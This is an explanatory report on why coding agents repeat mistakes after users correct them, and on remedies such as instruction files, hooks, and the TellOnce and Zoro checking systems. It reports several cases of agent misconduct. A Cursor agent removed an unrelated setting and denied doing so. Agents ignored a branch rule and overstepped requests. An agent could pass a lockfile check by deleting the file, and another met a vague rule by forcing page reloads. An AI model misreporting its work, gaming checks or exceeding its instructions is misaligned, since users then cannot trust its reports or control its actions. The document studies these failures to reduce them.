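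When a real model, GPT-6.1 Sol, ran in the same three harnesses, it kept the other person's change in all 99 valid runs, either by rereading the file or by adding its own text to the end. Current models seem to avoid most stale copies without help from the harness. But 99 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and adding text to the end of a file doesn't work when the agent has to replace a function.

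Claude Code's checks have become looser. Before version 2.1.208, it refused any edit to a file that had changed since Claude read it. Now it allows the edit if the text to be replaced still matches exactly and unambiguously, and it notifies Claude that the file contains other changes. Newer models can also use the Write tool on an existing file they haven't read in the current conversation, if they could have read it without asking permission. An agent in a new session could overwrite the pricing file this way without seeing the user's function.

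These checks can detect that a file changed, but not why. The user may have fixed a bug, a formatter may have changed the spacing, or the user may have tried something out and forgotten to remove it. If the agent reads the new rounding function and then replaces it, the checks don't flag the edit, because the agent's copy of the file was up to date.

### User edits that are wrong

*Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called SWE-Touch, released in August, to test what happens to users' mistaken edits. Such edits would do little harm if agents always overwrote users' code. User edits are common, appearing in 59.0% of sessions in the paper's analysis of the *SWE-chat* data.

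The main test used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in Python projects. For nearly all of them, a GPT-5.5 agent wrote a small edit that a confident developer might make based on a misunderstanding of the task. The edits changed seven lines on average. None solved the task alone, and most still caused the tests to fail when the researchers added the official solution on top. To succeed, an agent generally had to change or remove the user's edit.

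The harness inserted the edit when the agent first read or changed the relevant code. It also sent a message, written by GPT-4o in the role of the user, asking the agent to keep the edit and build on it. The harness did this up to three times per run, with increasingly insistent messages, and tried to restore the edit if the agent had removed it.

Nine models attempted the tasks three times alone and three times with the edits. The share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, with losses ranging from 1.3 points for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. The table shows six of the nine models. Its last column covers only failed runs on tasks the model had solved alone.

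| Model | Solved alone (%) | Solved with user edits (%) | Failed runs in which the agent changed or removed the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 79.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | 49.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | 15.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 18.0 |

The interruption itself doesn't explain the loss, since the average score for seven models changed by only 0.1 points when the user's edit was a helpful step towards the solution. The user's insistence doesn't explain much of it either. In a smaller test with four models, messages alone changed scores by between −2 and +3 points, while edits with no message lowered every model's score, by up to 9.5 points.

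Tan and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 examine all 526 runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without the edit. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting behaviour was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other incorrect behaviour, and in 11.6% it had corrected only part of the affected code.

This is evidence that agents don't always overwrite users' code, because an agent that always did would never fail by leaving that code in place. But the 63.3% figure can't be read as the share of user edits that agents keep, because the audit covers only failures and so excludes runs in which an agent removed the edit and repaired the code properly. In a separate sample of 90 runs, about half of them successful, agents acted against the user's last edit in 64 and kept or extended it in 25. Agents often override a user's code, even when the user has just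 insisted that they keep it.

An agent can also leave the user's code in place without deferring to the user. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 mistook the user's messages for prompt injection and said it would ignore them. It wrote the correct fix itself but never removed the user's code. The finished file contained three copies of it, and the tests failed.

The strongest models did well on the main test partly because they were willing to override the user, who was always wrong in that test. Claude Opus 4.8 typically removed the user's edit with `git checkout` or `git stash` and then rewrote the code. In the checkout session, the same commands could bring back the rounding bug. The test with helpful edits doesn't show whether agents keep good fixes, because an agent could delete a helpful edit and still solve the task its own way.

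Overriding the user may also work less well in larger projects. On 25 longer tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, the edits lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 56% to 46% and GPT-5.5's from 64% to 56%. With so few tasks, differences of this size could be chance, and both models now have successors.

### Complaints that are wrong

A user can also cause an agent to undo a good fix by complaining about code that works. Nghi Bui of Google studied this with five Gemini models, up to Gemini 4.0 Argon, in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (October 2026).

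In one session, a simulated user asked for code that keeps a website's cookies while logging in. The agent wrote it and its tests passed. The user then said the cookie handling "doesn't seem right. Redo it." The agent apologised and rewrote the code, but the new version failed three of the 153 hidden tests it had previously passed.

Bui's remedy is a claim checklist, which the agent writes before it reads the user's next message. In coding sessions, the agent lists three to ten claims about its current work. For each, it gives the probability that the claim is right and the evidence for it, such as a passing test, or admits that it is guessing. When the message arrives, the agent works out which claims it concerns and follows these rules:

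| The agent's recorded confidence | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the reported problem and revise only if it is real |
| Below 50% | Ask a question if several claims could be at fault | Fix that part and leave the rest alone |

The checklist also includes approaches that the user rejected or the agent ruled out, with the reasons. The agent may return to one of these only if the user's message gives new evidence for it.

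In the cookie session, an agent with the checklist had recorded 95% confidence that its code handled cookies correctly, citing a passing test. It did not change the code but asked the user which case needed fixing, and all 153 tests still passed.

To test whether timing matters, Bui gave each model 20 finished reports and calculations. The simulated user wrongly objected to 15 correct drafts and pointed out real errors in five flawed ones. The table combines the results from the five models.

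| When the agent wrote the checklist | Correct drafts it spoiled (%) | Flawed drafts it fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54.7 | 96 |
| After reading the complaint | 45.3 | 96 |
| Before reading the complaint | 12.0 | 92 |

The 96% and 92% results differ by a single draft. Writing the same checklist after the complaint helped much less, which Bui attributes to the agent reinterpreting its earlier checks to agree with the user. A separate test on code supports this explanation. When a complaint named no failing case, the models lost about as much confidence in requirements their code met as in those it didn't.

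The results for multi-turn coding are more mixed. The checklist reduced unnecessary edits after mistaken complaints in four of the five models, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made slightly more of them. Fewer unnecessary edits didn't reliably lead to more completed tasks. The share of tasks completed rose from 55% to 70% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 30% to 35% for 4.0 Argon, but fell for the other three models, most sharply for 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 45% to 20%. Most of these percentages come from only 20 tasks per model.

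The checklist can also make an agent too reluctant to change its code. In another experiment, four models finished and tested their code before a reviewer challenged one requirement, and a hidden test determined whether the reviewer was right. With the checklist, all four were less likely to break a requirement their code already met, but they also left the code unedited after a larger share of valid complaints. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so after 10 of 26 valid complaints with the checklist and 4 of 24 without it.

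A more selective version asks for the checklist only when the agent is less than 90% confident in its work as a whole. Bui tested it with four models in sessions that mixed valid and mistaken complaints. Bugs recurred in 3 of 80 sessions, down from 13 of 80, but several other methods did about as well. The agents also fixed a smaller share of the correctly reported bugs, 18 of 39 compared with 25 of 45 without any checklist. Gemini 3.8 Flash was an exception and fixed more of them.

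A mistaken complaint can also get into the checklist. In one session, an agent kept its working code after a vague objection, but then cited that objection in its next checklist as evidence that the code needed revision. When the user complained again, the agent rewrote the module, and the new version no longer met five of the six goals the old one had met.

The simulated users mostly made short objections with no example of what had failed. Real users often give more detail and may mix valid and mistaken points in one message. Even a vague complaint sometimes signals a real bug, so asking which case failed is safer than standing firm.

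### Knowing which fixes were deliberate

An agent that preserved every user edit would fail most of the tasks in SWE-Touch, and one that obeyed every complaint would damage the working cookie code. An agent that always trusted its own judgement over the user's would do fairly well in both cases, but it would also restore the faulty rounding function.

An agent therefore needs to know which changes the user made deliberately, and why. It can reasonably remove an accidental change, such as a leftover debugging line, when the task calls for that. A deliberate change can still be wrong, as some were in SWE-Touch, where the simulated users meant every edit they made. So the agent should test it and raise any problem before replacing it.

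The two versions of the rounding function give different results for a price of 1.005. But an agent that doesn't know why the user rewrote the function has little reason to try that price, and the project's existing tests pass with either version.

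## The correction work left to users

When an agent repeats a mistake, the user has to notice it, explain the correction again and undo any work that depends on the mistake. Because they trust the agent less, they may also start checking every later step. Researchers have measured how much correcting users do in total, but not how much of it is due to repeated mistakes.

### How often users step in

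The September 2026 version of *SWE-chat* contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In its Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

The pushback figure is far too high to use as a rate of repeated mistakes because it includes every correction, rejection and failure report, even complaints about first-time mistakes. It also includes messages that change the request midway, such as "actually, let's do X instead". A small model labelled the messages, and its labels for whether a message was pushback matched human labels in 79 of 100 test cases.

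Most sessions still went well by the study's ratings, but in one that scored 10 out of 100, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections. The data also miss many cases where the user gave up and discarded everything, because a session enters the collection only if the developer commits its log. If such sessions made up a tenth of the total and each scored zero, the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 65.9.

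Of all the code that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into the users' commits, the versions they saved in git. The cost of that code depended on who wrote it:

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions (%) | Median model cost per 100 committed lines | Median time per 100 committed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, more than 99% of it ("vibe coding") | 41.1 | $2.71 | 10.7 minutes |
| The user and the agent together | 33.9 | $0.92 | 5.5 minutes |
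| The user alone, with the agent explaining or debugging | 25.0 | $1.33 | 7.6 minutes |

These costs cover the model's tokens but not the user's time. The session times exclude pauses of more than two minutes, so they miss much of the time users spend reading code. Vibe coding was still more expensive than working together after the researchers adjusted for the type of request and project, though other differences between the sessions may explain some of the gap. Users pushed back in about 46% of turns in all three groups, so those who had the agent write all the code corrected it about as often as the others.

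### Noticing the repeat

A user who reads the commands as they run can easily spot a second `npm install`. The restored rounding function in the checkout session is much harder to notice because the tests still pass. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes interviews with developers who checked agents' work afterwards through outputs, explanations and summaries of changes. A summary that leaves out the rounding function gives the user no reason to look at it.

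Checking an agent's work takes time even when nothing is wrong. *Waypoint* (2026) cites an earlier study in which programmers spent 22.4% of their session time verifying the AI's work.

An agent can also force the user to repeat a review. *You'll need nerves of steel to work with AI agents* (Orchid, 2026) is a first-hand account of more than 100 hours with Cursor's Composer 2.5. Sometimes, after a long code review, Orchid asked for a change to one function and the agent changed all the files Orchid had already reviewed. At other times, it removed a setting unrelated to the task and denied doing so until Orchid told it to look at the record of changes.

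Orchid chose Composer because it was fast and cheap, but says using it wasted time and caused stress. This is one pseudonymous developer's account, and Orchid notes that stronger models may not have these problems.

### Explaining again

The simplest response to a repeated mistake is to repeat the instruction. In one *SWE-chat* session, a user asked the agent to update a README file, but it began running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

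Users may have to repeat a rule for days. *Are we the parents in the AI Agent relationship?* (Guadagno, 2026) is another first-hand account, of GitHub Copilot coordinating a team of agents. Guadagno required every piece of work to have its own branch (a separate line of changes) and to go through a pull request. Guadagno repeated the rule several times over three days, yet the agents did the last three jobs directly on the main branch.

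Guadagno and Copilot then added written instructions, git hooks and an automatic check on pull requests. On the next job, the agents worked on the main branch again. Copilot's explanation, which may be wrong, was that its files already contained the rule, but the hooks ran only when someone committed or pushed changes, too late to stop the editing. Guadagno had started by stating a rule and now had to build and repair a system to enforce it.

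How a user corrects a model may also matter. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. Anthropic's analysis tool used a language model to label each conversation, and the Stanford researchers received only grouped results, to protect users' privacy. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. The model alone caused 38.6% of the friction and the user alone caused 19.4%. Both contributed to the remaining 42.0%, typically because the user left something out and the model guessed wrong.

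Users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. The researchers called an outcome productive if the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning. By that measure, three strategies did best:

- challenging the model's reasoning, at 81.5%
- asking for a simpler output, at 80.3%
- correcting a factual error, at 76.8%

Rewording the same request did comparatively badly, with unproductive outcomes in 19.8% of cases and mixed outcomes in some of the others.

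In the checkout session, the user could reword the earlier correction ("Please use the real test service") or challenge the reasoning behind the mock ("This mock accepts every card, so how would the test catch a declined one?"). The study suggests that challenging the reasoning is worth trying, but it can't show that doing so would prevent another repeat, because a conversation could count as productive even if the model made the same mistake later. People also choose a strategy to suit the problem, and a factual error may be easier to fix than a vague misunderstanding. The data exclude Claude Code and other agents.

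*I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (Illingworth, 2026) applies the study's categories to 366 of Illingworth's own sessions. When something went wrong, Illingworth challenged the model's reasoning 1.5% of the time, named a specific error 3.8% of the time, and 71.8% of the time said only that the result was wrong, leaving the model to work out the rest. These are one person's habits, but they show how easily a user can object without explaining.

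Users can avoid some of this work by paying for more computation. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), 18 runs of Claude Opus 4.7 needed a total of 16 corrective prompts at one reasoning setting, while 18 runs at a higher setting needed three. The median model cost rose by between 9% and 29%, depending on the setup. These counts include all corrective prompts, not only those for repeated mistakes.

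### Undoing what the agent built on it

Users in *SWE-chat* deleted 29.8% of the code that agents wrote, and agents rewrote about another 8%, typically after the user objected. In 92 of 100 deletions checked, the code didn't reappear in the commit in any form. Some of the deleted code may have been a useful experiment, so the deletion rate doesn't measure mistakes.

The later a user notices a repeated mistake, the more there is to undo. If the user sees the second `npm install` at once, the agent only has to reinstall one library with pnpm. If the user finds it a day later, the agent may have written and tested the discount-code field with package versions other than those pnpm recorded, and someone has to test it again. If the rounding function is corrected after the shop opens, the orders it has already mispriced still need to be corrected.

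Some users stop the agent before there is anything to undo. In *SWE-chat*, finishing the plan and moving on to the work accounted for 14.7% of agents' last actions before an interruption but only 0.1% of all tool calls.

Users also take over the repair themselves. Tang and colleagues found that developers did this in 5.52% of visible resolutions, and in 13.33% when the agent had gone beyond the request. They suggest that pressing an undo button is easier than telling an agent what to reverse. An undo button may not help when the damage is outside the code. Damage affected something outside the project in 7.82% of the damaging episodes in terminal sessions, compared with 1.60% of those in code editors.

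### Checking every later step

After a repeat, a user may decide to check everything the agent does. This can easily cost more than the repeats themselves. Take the earlier example of a session with 50 opportunities to break a correction and an agent that breaks it 2% of the time. Suppose each repeat costs the user six minutes: one to notice it, one to explain again and four to undo the work. Without extra checks, the expected cost is:

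50 × 0.02 × 6 = 6 minutes

If the user instead spends half a minute checking at each opportunity, the checks alone cost:

50 × 0.5 = 25 minutes

The checks don't prevent the repeat either. They only catch it sooner. If an early catch reduces the cost of a repeat from six minutes to two, the total with checking is 27 minutes. For the two approaches to cost the same, the agent's lapse rate p would have to satisfy:

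50 × p × 6 = 25 + 50 × p × 2

This gives p = 0.125, so checking every step pays only if the agent breaks the correction more than one time in eight.

The example assumes that the user eventually notices every repeat and that each one wastes about the same amount of time. If one repeat in 20 instead destroys ten hours of work, the average loss per repeat is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 600 = 35.7 minutes, and checking every step becomes worthwhile. A user who can tell which five of the 50 steps could do such damage can check only those, which takes two and a half minutes. An automated check, once it works, takes almost none of the user's time at each step.

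Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that 29% of developers in a large survey trusted the accuracy of AI, down from 40% in previous years. But not all developers respond by checking more. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), one participant recalled being much more cautious six months earlier, while another was spending more time checking whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure.

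Experience seems to change how people check an agent's work as well as how much they check. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupted it more often. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for signs of trouble, which makes sense if the signs appear before the damage is done. But *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort, and these can be the cases where a mistake would be serious.

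*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that the burden of mandatory human inspection already outweighs its benefit for routine changes, and that agents should take over reviewing. That could save users a lot of time, but a reviewing agent would need the users' corrections in its context too. Without "use pnpm in this repository and never npm", it might not flag a working `npm install`.

### When nobody is there to correct the agent

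In interactive work, the user can usually object soon after the agent acts. The median Claude Code turn in *SWE-chat* lasted about 20 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. Agents can also run unattended for much longer. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports that single Codex runs regularly last six hours or more, often while people sleep.

A mistake repeated early in a long unattended run can affect hours of later work. A user who finds it the next morning has more to undo, has to work out what happened, and still pays for the computation. In the forum post *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, one user reported a bill of about $453 for a single day of autonomous Codex sessions. Tang and colleagues saw few mistakes fixed without an objection from the developer, and they doubt that constant review can scale to agents working in the background.

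If the person who started the agent doesn't check its work, the checking falls to whoever reviews the pull request. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people who had reviewed code. The paper uses "reviewability debt" to mean the explanation, testing and ownership that a submitter leaves out and reviewers have to make up for. Among respondents, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since pull requests from AI became common in their projects. Of the 200 who gave substantive answers about how their habits had changed, 62.5% described deeper checks, such as running the code themselves.

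Reviewers also have to repeat explanations. One respondent said that AI forced them to "front load a lot of tacit knowledge as context, over and over again". Another said they explain things when reviewing a person's work so that the author learns, but treat reviews of AI work as purely transactional. This makes sense, since an agent doesn't automatically carry the lesson into its next session. The survey relies on self-reports, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

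Review can also come late. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found that pull requests from Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, which leaves time for other work to build on a repeated mistake. But the study also found that developers reversed pull requests from Codex about half as often as those from people, which is a reason not to distrust every agent equally. Its data end in July 2025.

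Some users are less able to correct agents than others. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the greatest difficulty reviewing agents' output. A beginner who accepted a colleague's correction without fully understanding it may not recognise the same mistake when the agent repeats it in a different form.

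If neither the user nor a reviewer notices a repeated mistake, it may harm people outside the project. In the checkout session, the old rounding function would cost the shop a cent on some orders by charging too little. The mock could hide a fault in how the page handles declined cards until customers ran into it while trying to pay.

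## Ways to make a correction hold

A user who keeps having to correct the same mistake can repeat the correction, restart the session, write the rule in a file, set up a check on the agent's work, or block the action. Each remedy depends less than the one before it on the model following instructions. Repeating the correction works only if the model follows it, while blocking a command stops it from running even if the model issues it.

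| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the correction | A correction that is missing or far back in the context | Training habits, rejected code still in the context |
| Restarting or rewinding | Failed attempts that the model may copy | Training habits, old patterns in the project's files |
| Instruction file | Loss through compaction or a new session | Failure to follow a rule that is in the context |
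| Checking the result | Repeats from any cause, if the check can detect them | Harm done before the check runs |
| Blocking the action | Repeats from any cause, if they take an expected form | The same act in another form |

Much of the practical advice comes from Anthropic's documentation for its own product, Claude Code, and researchers have tested only parts of it.

### Repeating the correction

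Anthropic advises users to correct Claude as soon as it goes off track. Repeating a correction puts it at the end of the context and restores it if a summary has dropped it. In the recreation of the deleted-inbox incident, restating the rule after compaction more than halved the number of sessions with deletions. But repeating a correction doesn't remove the rejected work from the context or change the model's habits.

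A script called a hook can repeat a correction after every compaction. Claude Code runs the script and adds its output to the context. The example in Anthropic's hooks guide prints a reminder to use Bun, another JavaScript tool, instead of npm. In the checkout project, the hook would print "Use pnpm in this repository and never npm."

Anthropic also suggests telling the summariser what to keep, either when running `/compact` or through a standing request in CLAUDE.md. This is less dependable than a hook. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, summarisers dropped most lasting rules from long chats even when asked to keep them. The paper's constraint extractor stored the rules separately, and a hook's reminder also bypasses the summary. But this hook runs only after compaction, so it doesn't help when a correction is sixty tool calls back in a session that hasn't been compacted.

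### Restarting and rewinding

If the user has corrected Claude more than twice on the same issue, Anthropic recommends clearing the conversation and starting again with a better prompt that includes what the user has learned. It says this "almost always outperforms" a long session full of corrections. The threshold of two seems to be a rule of thumb, since Anthropic presents its advice as patterns that worked for its own teams and other users.

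Experiments support the general idea of restarting in a new session. In Chroma's tests, models answered better from the relevant parts of a chat history than from the whole history, and Cheng and colleagues found that wrong drafts in the context lowered most models' scores. But Chroma's researchers picked out the relevant parts, and a user who restarts has to do that alone. Anything they leave out of the new prompt is lost unless a file contains it. Someone annoyed by a second `npm install` would remember to mention pnpm, but might forget the ban on mocks because the agent hadn't broken it yet. Restarting also doesn't weaken the model's tendency to use npm.

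Rewinding loses less. In Claude Code, the user can return to any earlier prompt and restore the conversation, the code or both. For example, they could go back to just before the first `npm install` and add "use pnpm" to the request. The new request has to include the rule because rewinding also removes the original correction. In the AgentRewind experiments, agents that rewound without a note about the failed attempt solved fewer tasks than agents that couldn't rewind.

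Claude Code's checkpoints also cover only changes made with its file-editing tools. `npm install` is a shell command, so rewinding does not remove the packages it installed or `package-lock.json`, the file where npm records their versions. An agent that later finds this file could reasonably conclude that the project uses npm.

### Writing the rule in a file

Anthropic recommends adding a rule to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when the user repeats a correction from the last session. The rule should be specific enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly", or "Use pnpm in this repository and never npm".

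If the user asks Claude to remember to use pnpm, Claude saves the rule in its own notes. These notes stay on one computer, and the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index at the start of a session. A CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder is more dependable. The harness loads it in full and reloads it after compaction, and the user can share it with the rest of the team through git.

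Users can also tie a rule to certain files, so it loads only when Claude works with them. A ban on payment mocks could load whenever Claude opens a payment test, which is when it matters most. But the rule might not load if Claude put the mock in a file the rule doesn't cover.

A rule in a file that the harness doesn't load is of little use. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study in which agents without a reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

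An instruction file carries a correction into new sessions but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Anthropic calls these files context, "not enforced configuration". It recommends keeping each one under 200 lines and says that if Claude keeps breaking a rule, the file is probably too long.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested that advice in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6. CLAUDE.md told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction, agents wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions, so any compliance came from the file.

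| Length of CLAUDE.md | Functions with the comment (%) |
|---|---|
| 25 lines | 60.0 |
| 100 lines | 65.2 |
| 250 lines | 67.7 |
| 500 lines | 64.0 |

The differences between shorter and longer files were small enough to be chance. Moving the rule within the file or adding a second file that contradicted it also made no detectable difference. The study could have missed a small effect of length, and it didn't test files longer than 500 lines. Still, shortening the file probably won't make an agent follow a rule it has been ignoring.

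The task mattered much more. Agents added the comment to 84.4% of functions when building a button, but to only 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar. Compliance also declined within sessions. Each further function lowered the odds of compliance by an average of 5.6%. At that rate, an agent that starts at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, would be at 63% ten functions later:

3 × 0.944¹⁰ = 1.69, and 1.69 / (1 + 1.69) = 63%

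The actual decline was uneven, and much of it occurred in the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to test it, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, it helps explain how an agent can follow CLAUDE.md at the start of a session and later stop.

Agents' compliance is also mixed in real projects. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instruction files from 268 repositories with 6,541 commits by agents. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but compliance was sharply split between instructions they followed consistently and ones they almost never followed. Part of this split arises because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit, so compliance with each of them could only be 0% or 100%.

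Instruction files also need upkeep. One programmer interviewed for another study said that when AGENTS.md gets too bloated, the agent starts applying rules where it shouldn't. Claude Code has a command that looks for outdated and contradictory instructions and proposes edits. A line in the file that gives existing code priority over the written rules can limit the harm from outdated rules, but it may also undermine new rules that the code doesn't follow yet.

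### Checking the result

A check can catch a repeat even when nobody knows why it happened. For the rounding function, the user only needs to add an ordinary test that expects 1.005 to round to 1.01. The test will fail if the agent restores the old function.

A script could enforce the pnpm rule by failing whenever `package-lock.json` appears in the project. The agent would then have to fix the failure before finishing, ideally by reinstalling the package with pnpm. But the check runs after the installation, so it can't prevent the mistake, and an agent could pass it by deleting the file and leaving the npm packages in place.

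Claude Code can run such a script each time Claude tries to end its turn, and make Claude continue if the script fails. After eight failures in a row without progress, Claude Code lets the turn end anyway, so an unattended session can finish with the rule still broken.

Many rules are harder to check. Voria and colleagues found 8,726 explicit instructions that told the agent to do something concrete, and they could produce checking scripts for 4,123 of them (47%). For example, "Run the linter" clearly tells the agent to run a program that looks for errors, but the finished files don't show whether the agent did it. A hook that receives the agent's commands could check this rule.

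Checks outside the model can make agents follow rules more often. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that ContextCov, which turns the rules in AGENTS.md into such checks, reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

### TellOnce: turning corrections into checks

TellOnce, the system built by Zhou and colleagues, creates rules and checks from what the user says in conversation. The pnpm correction would go through these steps:

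1. A language model decides whether the user's message might contain a lasting correction. "Use pnpm in this repository and never npm" does, but "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" doesn't.
2. The model reads the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected and where the rule applies. It has to support its interpretation with the user's exact words.
3. It compares the rule with those already saved, then adds a new rule or revises an old one.
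4. The system writes a check that states when the rule applies, what evidence the check needs and what counts as a violation. Simple code can check only a few kinds of rule that apply everywhere without exceptions. The pnpm rule covers one repository, so a language model has to check it.
5. The system tests the check on three to nine examples, such as a `pnpm add` command, an `npm install` command and an `npm install` in a different repository. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers. The check becomes active only if the labels match and the check itself gives the right results.
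6. In later tasks, the system shows the agent the rules that apply and checks its commands, files and replies. It can reject a command before it runs or ask for a revision, up to three times per user message. The agent can appeal a verdict once before it delivers its answer.

If the rule is clear but the system can't produce a reliable check, the agent still gets the rule as text. This happens often. In a test with 31 rules, the system correctly identified 19 that it couldn't check, and it produced fully working checks for only 8 of the other 12.

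#### The access–compliance gap

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether checks could narrow this gap, in the same diagnostic that revealed it. They drew the test tasks from 19 of the developer's 142 recorded cases, and the rules and memories from the other 123. The table gives the average for six models.

| What the agent had | Checks satisfied (%) |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6 |
| Up to five notes retrieved by the memory system Mem0 | 42.5 |
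| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0 |
| All the rules | 55.0 |
| The relevant rules, compiled into checks | 70.1 |

Leaving out irrelevant rules didn't help, which agrees with McMillan's results on file length. Compiling the relevant rules into checks raised compliance by 16.1 percentage points. The compiled rules were also more precise about when they applied, so part of the gain may have come from that precision rather than from the checks.

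Almost 30% of the checks still failed. Typically, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan but didn't follow it in the finished work. Sometimes it recognised the rule but treated it as less important than completing the task. The percentages reflect one developer's preferences and could be quite different for someone else.

#### Results on later tasks

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether corrections carried over to new tasks. Simulated users with fixed preferences corrected the agents on learning tasks. The researchers froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. They used ClawArena, whose tasks take place in a changing workspace, and travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena.

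The table shows the share of questions where the agent violated at least one preference. PGMem is the strongest competing memory system. "Rules as text" means the agent saw the relevant TellOnce rules but had no checks. Zoro is a separate system that makes agents prove they have followed each rule.

| Benchmark and model | No memory (%) | Zoro (%) | PGMem (%) | Rules as text (%) | TellOnce (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
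| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 99.3 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 55.4 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 57.8 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

TellOnce had the lowest violation rate in all six settings, while task scores changed little. Many violations remained on ClawArena, especially with Claude Haiku 4.5, which still broke a preference in more than two-thirds of the questions. On MemoryArena, most of the improvement came from turning the corrections into clear written rules, and checking added at most 2.7 percentage points. On ClawArena, checking added 15 to 16 points.

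These results may overstate how well TellOnce works, because the same model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, ran TellOnce's checks and graded the final answers. The grader received the users' actual preferences and wasn't told which system had produced each answer, but it could still miss the same violations as the checker.

The researchers also tested coding tasks from the SWE-Together benchmark and measured the quality of the work, but not repeated mistakes. After the models learned from 60 earlier tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's final score on 49 new ones rose from 62.8 to 68.2, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose only from 57.6 to 58.2.

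TellOnce also becomes less accurate as rules accumulate. With 47 saved rules, it found 93.3% of those that applied to a task, but with 497 it found only 80.0%. The share of selected rules that applied fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. An agent that a user has corrected for years could therefore miss more of the relevant rules and apply more irrelevant ones.

### Zoro: proof before the next step

*ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Zoro, that takes rules the user has already written and adds the relevant ones to each step of the agent's plan. The user decides which rules are strict. Before the agent can mark a step as finished, it must submit evidence that it followed each strict rule, and for some rules it must also run a test. When the user dislikes how the agent applied a rule, they can attach a note, which Zoro later uses to propose better wording.

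The agent would have to show that it used pnpm for the step that adds the date library. Zoro can stop the agent from moving on without this evidence, but it doesn't stop `npm install` from running. The agent also writes the evidence itself, so it could describe the pnpm command and leave out an earlier npm command. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence doesn't guarantee compliance.

They compared four setups on nine programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an agent called Cline. Two software engineers graded the results.

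| Setup | Rules followed (%) |
|---|---|
| Rules in AGENTS.md only | 51 |
| Agent also marks steps as complete | 55 |
| Plan also includes the relevant rules | 68 |
| Agent also submits evidence for each rule | 80 |

The full Zoro system helped most with rules about how the agent works, such as asking before a destructive action. Compliance with these rules rose from 35% to 87%, while compliance with rules about the code itself rose from 59% to 75%. This is encouraging for the pnpm rule, which concerns a command. But Zoro used about four times as many tokens as ordinary coding, and the study ran each setup only once per task.

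Vague rules let agents follow the wording without doing what the user intended. For example, one rule said the page must show changes without a "hard refresh", meaning users shouldn't have to reload it. The agent wrote code that reloaded the page automatically.

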